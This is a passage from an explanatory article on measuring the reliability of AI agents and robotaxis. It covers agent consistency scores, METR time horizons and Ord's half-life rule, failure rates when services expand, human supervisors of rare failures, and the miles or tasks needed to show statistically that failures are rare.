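- *Predictability* improved in one way. Newer models were better calibrated, but they didn't reliably get better at telling their successes from their failures. On GAIA, some of the newest models got worse at it.
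- *Robustness* was already high for tool failures and changes of format. Rewording an instruction still caused trouble for many models, though the newest were modestly better.
- *Consistency* remained low. Agents usually chose similar kinds of action each time but took them in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied a lot.

Calibration can improve without helping anyone find the failures. An agent that succeeds on 80 tasks in 100 and reports 80 percent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't indicate which 20 tasks failed.

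Rabanser and colleagues suggest that calibration and safety improved because developers trained for them. If so, consistency might also improve once developers aim for it. Larger models won't necessarily be more consistent, since the smaller ones in the study were often at least as consistent. A larger model may be able to do a task in several ways and use a different one each time.

The consistency score can also fall when an agent improves. An agent that fails a task all five times scores 1 on it. If a better version succeeds half the time, its score drops towards 0, even though it is more useful. Once success is very common, success rate and consistency rise together. An agent that succeeds 95 percent of the time on every task scores 0.81, and one that never fails scores 1. Low consistency may therefore be partly a stage between failing a task and mastering it.

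Five attempts is also a small sample. An agent with a true 80 percent chance of success on every task will sometimes succeed all five times and appear perfectly consistent. Its consistency score will average about 0.49 instead of 0.36, so these scores may overstate how consistent agents are.

Rabanser and colleagues list other limitations. Their two sets of tasks cover only a small part of what agents do, and the airline set has only 26 tasks. They used one harness for each set, and another might have given different results. The language model that judged safety can make mistakes. The researchers also turned off random word choice, which developers often leave on, so agents may look more reliable than they are in use. The full set of 50 airline tasks had some faulty answer keys, so an agent could confidently give the right answer and lose marks for overconfidence. Removing the faulty tasks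 raised predictability and safety for almost every agent but did not reliably raise consistency, so errors in the test don't explain the low consistency.

### Longer tasks and the half-life argument

Another way to measure progress is by the length of the tasks an agent can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the AI testing organisation METR, introduced the 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when a model has a 50 percent chance of completing it. METR times people on software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length. It found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days.

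Half the time is not good enough for most work, so METR also estimates an 80 percent horizon. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple link between the two in 2025. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, perhaps because a long task is a chain of small steps and one bad step ruins it. Its chance of success then has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. If *h* is the 50 percent horizon,

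*chance of success on a task of length t = 0.5^(t/h)*

An agent with a horizon of one hour succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Setting the chance of success to 0.8 gives the 80 percent horizon:

*t = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 × h*

For 99 percent success, the tasks would have to be about 69 times shorter than the 50 percent horizon.

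If Ord is right, each time the 50 percent horizon doubles, the chance of failure per minute halves, and the 80 and 99 percent horizons double as well. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would need about 1.6 doublings to complete 80 percent of them, or seven months if each doubling takes 131 days. Reaching 99 percent would take about six doublings, or a little over two years.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, doesn't fit the rule well. METR first estimated its 50 percent horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. If the chance of failure per minute were constant, its 80 percent horizon would be about a third of that, or 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes. The model therefore failed more often on fairly short tasks than a constant rate would predict. It must also have done better than predicted on long ones, because its success curve falls more slowly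 beyond the 50 percent point.

The most likely explanation is that two tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that among tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Under the half-life rule, it would have had roughly the same chance of success on all of them. If a few 20-minute tasks require something the model can't do, its success rate on 20-minute tasks stays low even if they have few steps. The model may easily complete a three-hour task that consists entirely of things it does well.

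This makes short tasks less safe than the half-life rule implies. A manager who divides a five-hour job into half-hour pieces can't assume that each piece will nearly always succeed. Higher reliability also takes longer to reach. If the ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 stayed the same, moving from 50 to 80 percent success on tasks of a given length would take about 3.4 doublings, or 15 months at the same pace, instead of the seven months implied by the half-life rule.

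The comparison rests on one model and uncertain estimates. METR's estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes had a 95 percent confidence interval of under two hours to 21 hours. The larger task set gave 5 hours 20 minutes and a narrower interval, but only five of its 31 longest tasks had measured human times, and the rest were estimated. METR says that the 50 and 80 percent horizons have followed very similar trends, so failures on short tasks are becoming rarer too, although the 80 percent horizon started out shorter.

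METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Some models are also now too capable for the test to measure reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The tasks also have clearer instructions and measures of success than most jobs, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of work, including using a computer and driving. The trends were similarly exponential, but the time horizons differed greatly between domains, so a model's progress in programming is a poor guide to how soon it will be able to handle an airline's refunds.

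### Updates and harder conditions

A software update can remove one fault and add another. Waymo's school-bus fault first appeared in a routine release, and the company's later corrections for buses and closed lanes didn't end either problem. Suppose each release removes a fifth of the existing faults and introduces two new ones. A system that starts with 50 faults would have 42 after one release, but the number would never fall below 10, because at that point each release adds as many faults as it removes. Engineers could lower that limit by introducing fewer new faults or removing a larger share of the old ones, but faults become harder to find as they become rarer.

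Expansion can hide an improvement altogether. Suppose a car fails once per million miles and engineers halve that rate. The company then decides that the car is ready for freeways, where it fails five times per million miles and spends a tenth of its distance. The average is

*0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.95 failures per million miles*

which is almost where it started, although the car is twice as good on the streets it already knew.

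How much expansion raises failure rates depends on how different the new conditions are. Atlanta was a new city for Waymo, with a high human crash rate, but its streets posed many of the problems the cars had already met elsewhere. Over 8.6 million miles there, Waymo's cars had 87 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, slightly better than their overall 82 percent. Freeways were a bigger change, and by November 2026 Waymo had suspended its freeway service twice, according to the Los Angeles Times.

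Companies can limit the harm from each new condition by expanding in smaller steps. In October 2026, Tesla extended its robotaxi hours in Austin by one hour, to 11 p.m. According to the Los Angeles Times, Elon Musk said the company hadn't gone later because it was still working on how to avoid pets that are hard to see at night, such as grey kittens on grey tarmac. Even with small steps, a company's average failure rate will depend on its business decisions as well as its engineering for as long as it keeps adding places and hours.

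### People who supervise rare failures

Human supervisors catch some of a system's failures, but they may get worse at it as the failures become rarer. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. When a machine takes over the routine part of a job, operators still have to handle the unusual part, but they lose the practice that would have prepared them for it. They also have to stay alert for something that hardly ever happens, which people do badly.

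The harm that gets through depends on both the machine and the supervisor:

*uncaught failures = failures × share that the supervisor misses*

A modest improvement in an agent can let more errors through if the person checking its work becomes less careful. Suppose an airline employee approves refunds that a language-model agent proposes. At first the agent gets 10 in 100 wrong and she catches nine of them, so one gets through. A better agent gets 5 in 100 wrong, but she trusts it more, reads less carefully and catches only 70 percent of the errors. On average, 1.5 wrong refunds now get through, even though the agent's error rate has halved. If the agent improves enough to get only 1 in 100 wrong, the result is at least as good as it was at first, even if she approves everything without reading it.

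Remote workers for robotaxis and delivery robots face a version of this problem. Waymo's workers answer questions all day, which gives them plenty of practice with ordinary ones but won't prepare them well for a police standoff or a citywide blackout. If a delivery robot needs help a third less often, as Serve claims for its new model, the company can assign each supervisor 50% more robots for the same workload. The supervisor will then know less about what each robot was doing when it needs help.

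Companies can give people artificial practice at spotting problems. Airport X-ray systems sometimes add the image of a weapon to a harmless bag, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many weapons they miss. An airline could similarly add a few deliberately wrong refunds to the queue.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that the less people check an agent's work, the more reliable it needs to be. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time can be useful to a programmer who reviews everything it writes, but might be unacceptable if it paid out refunds by itself.

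### Why proof takes so long

The rarer a failure is, the longer it takes to show that its rate has fallen. Deaths are the clearest example. As with Coco's shelter crashes, the chance of driving a given distance without a death is *e*^(−rate × miles).

Suppose a company wants to show that its rate is below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the American average in the mid-2010s. To be 95 percent confident, it must drive so far without a death that a car at that rate would have had only a 5 percent chance of doing so:

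*miles = ln 20 / (1.09 / 100 million) = 275 million*

Waymo's cars had driven almost exactly that far by the end of June 2026, but not without a death. The Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes that involved a Waymo. One was a collision of at least five vehicles in San Francisco, one killed a motorcyclist who hit a Waymo in Arizona, and one killed a pedestrian in Dallas. Waymo didn't appear to be at fault in any of them. However, the human average also includes people who weren't at fault, so a fair comparison has to count all three. The distance needed rises with each death:

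| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Waymo was driving 4 million miles a week in early 2026. At that pace, it takes about 16 months to cover 275 million miles and nearly three and a half years to cover 711 million. If the cars' true death rate were only a fifth below the human one, the company would need about 5 billion miles to show it, which would take 24 years. Injury crashes are about 350 times as common as deaths at the human benchmark, so Waymo can already show a clear difference in injury crashes.

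The software also changes during those years. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases because separating them would leave too few per release for a reliable comparison. This is reasonable for measuring the whole programme's effect, but a new release might be better or worse than the average of the old ones, and it starts with no miles of its own.

Simulation is faster than testing on real roads. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results suggest that the cars could prevent many deaths, but they come from Waymo's own simulator and cover only crashes that people had, so they can't reveal a fatal mistake that only a robotaxi would make.

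Language-model agents are easier to test, because a developer can run thousands of attempts at once without endangering anyone. But the same arithmetic applies. To show with 95 percent confidence that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, a developer needs about 3,000 different tasks without a failure. An agent that completed all 26 of the airline tasks could still fail on up to 11 percent of similar ones. Repeating the same tasks doesn't help much, because an agent that can do a task once will often do it again. By the time someone has written and checked 3,000 new tasks, the developer may well have replaced the model.
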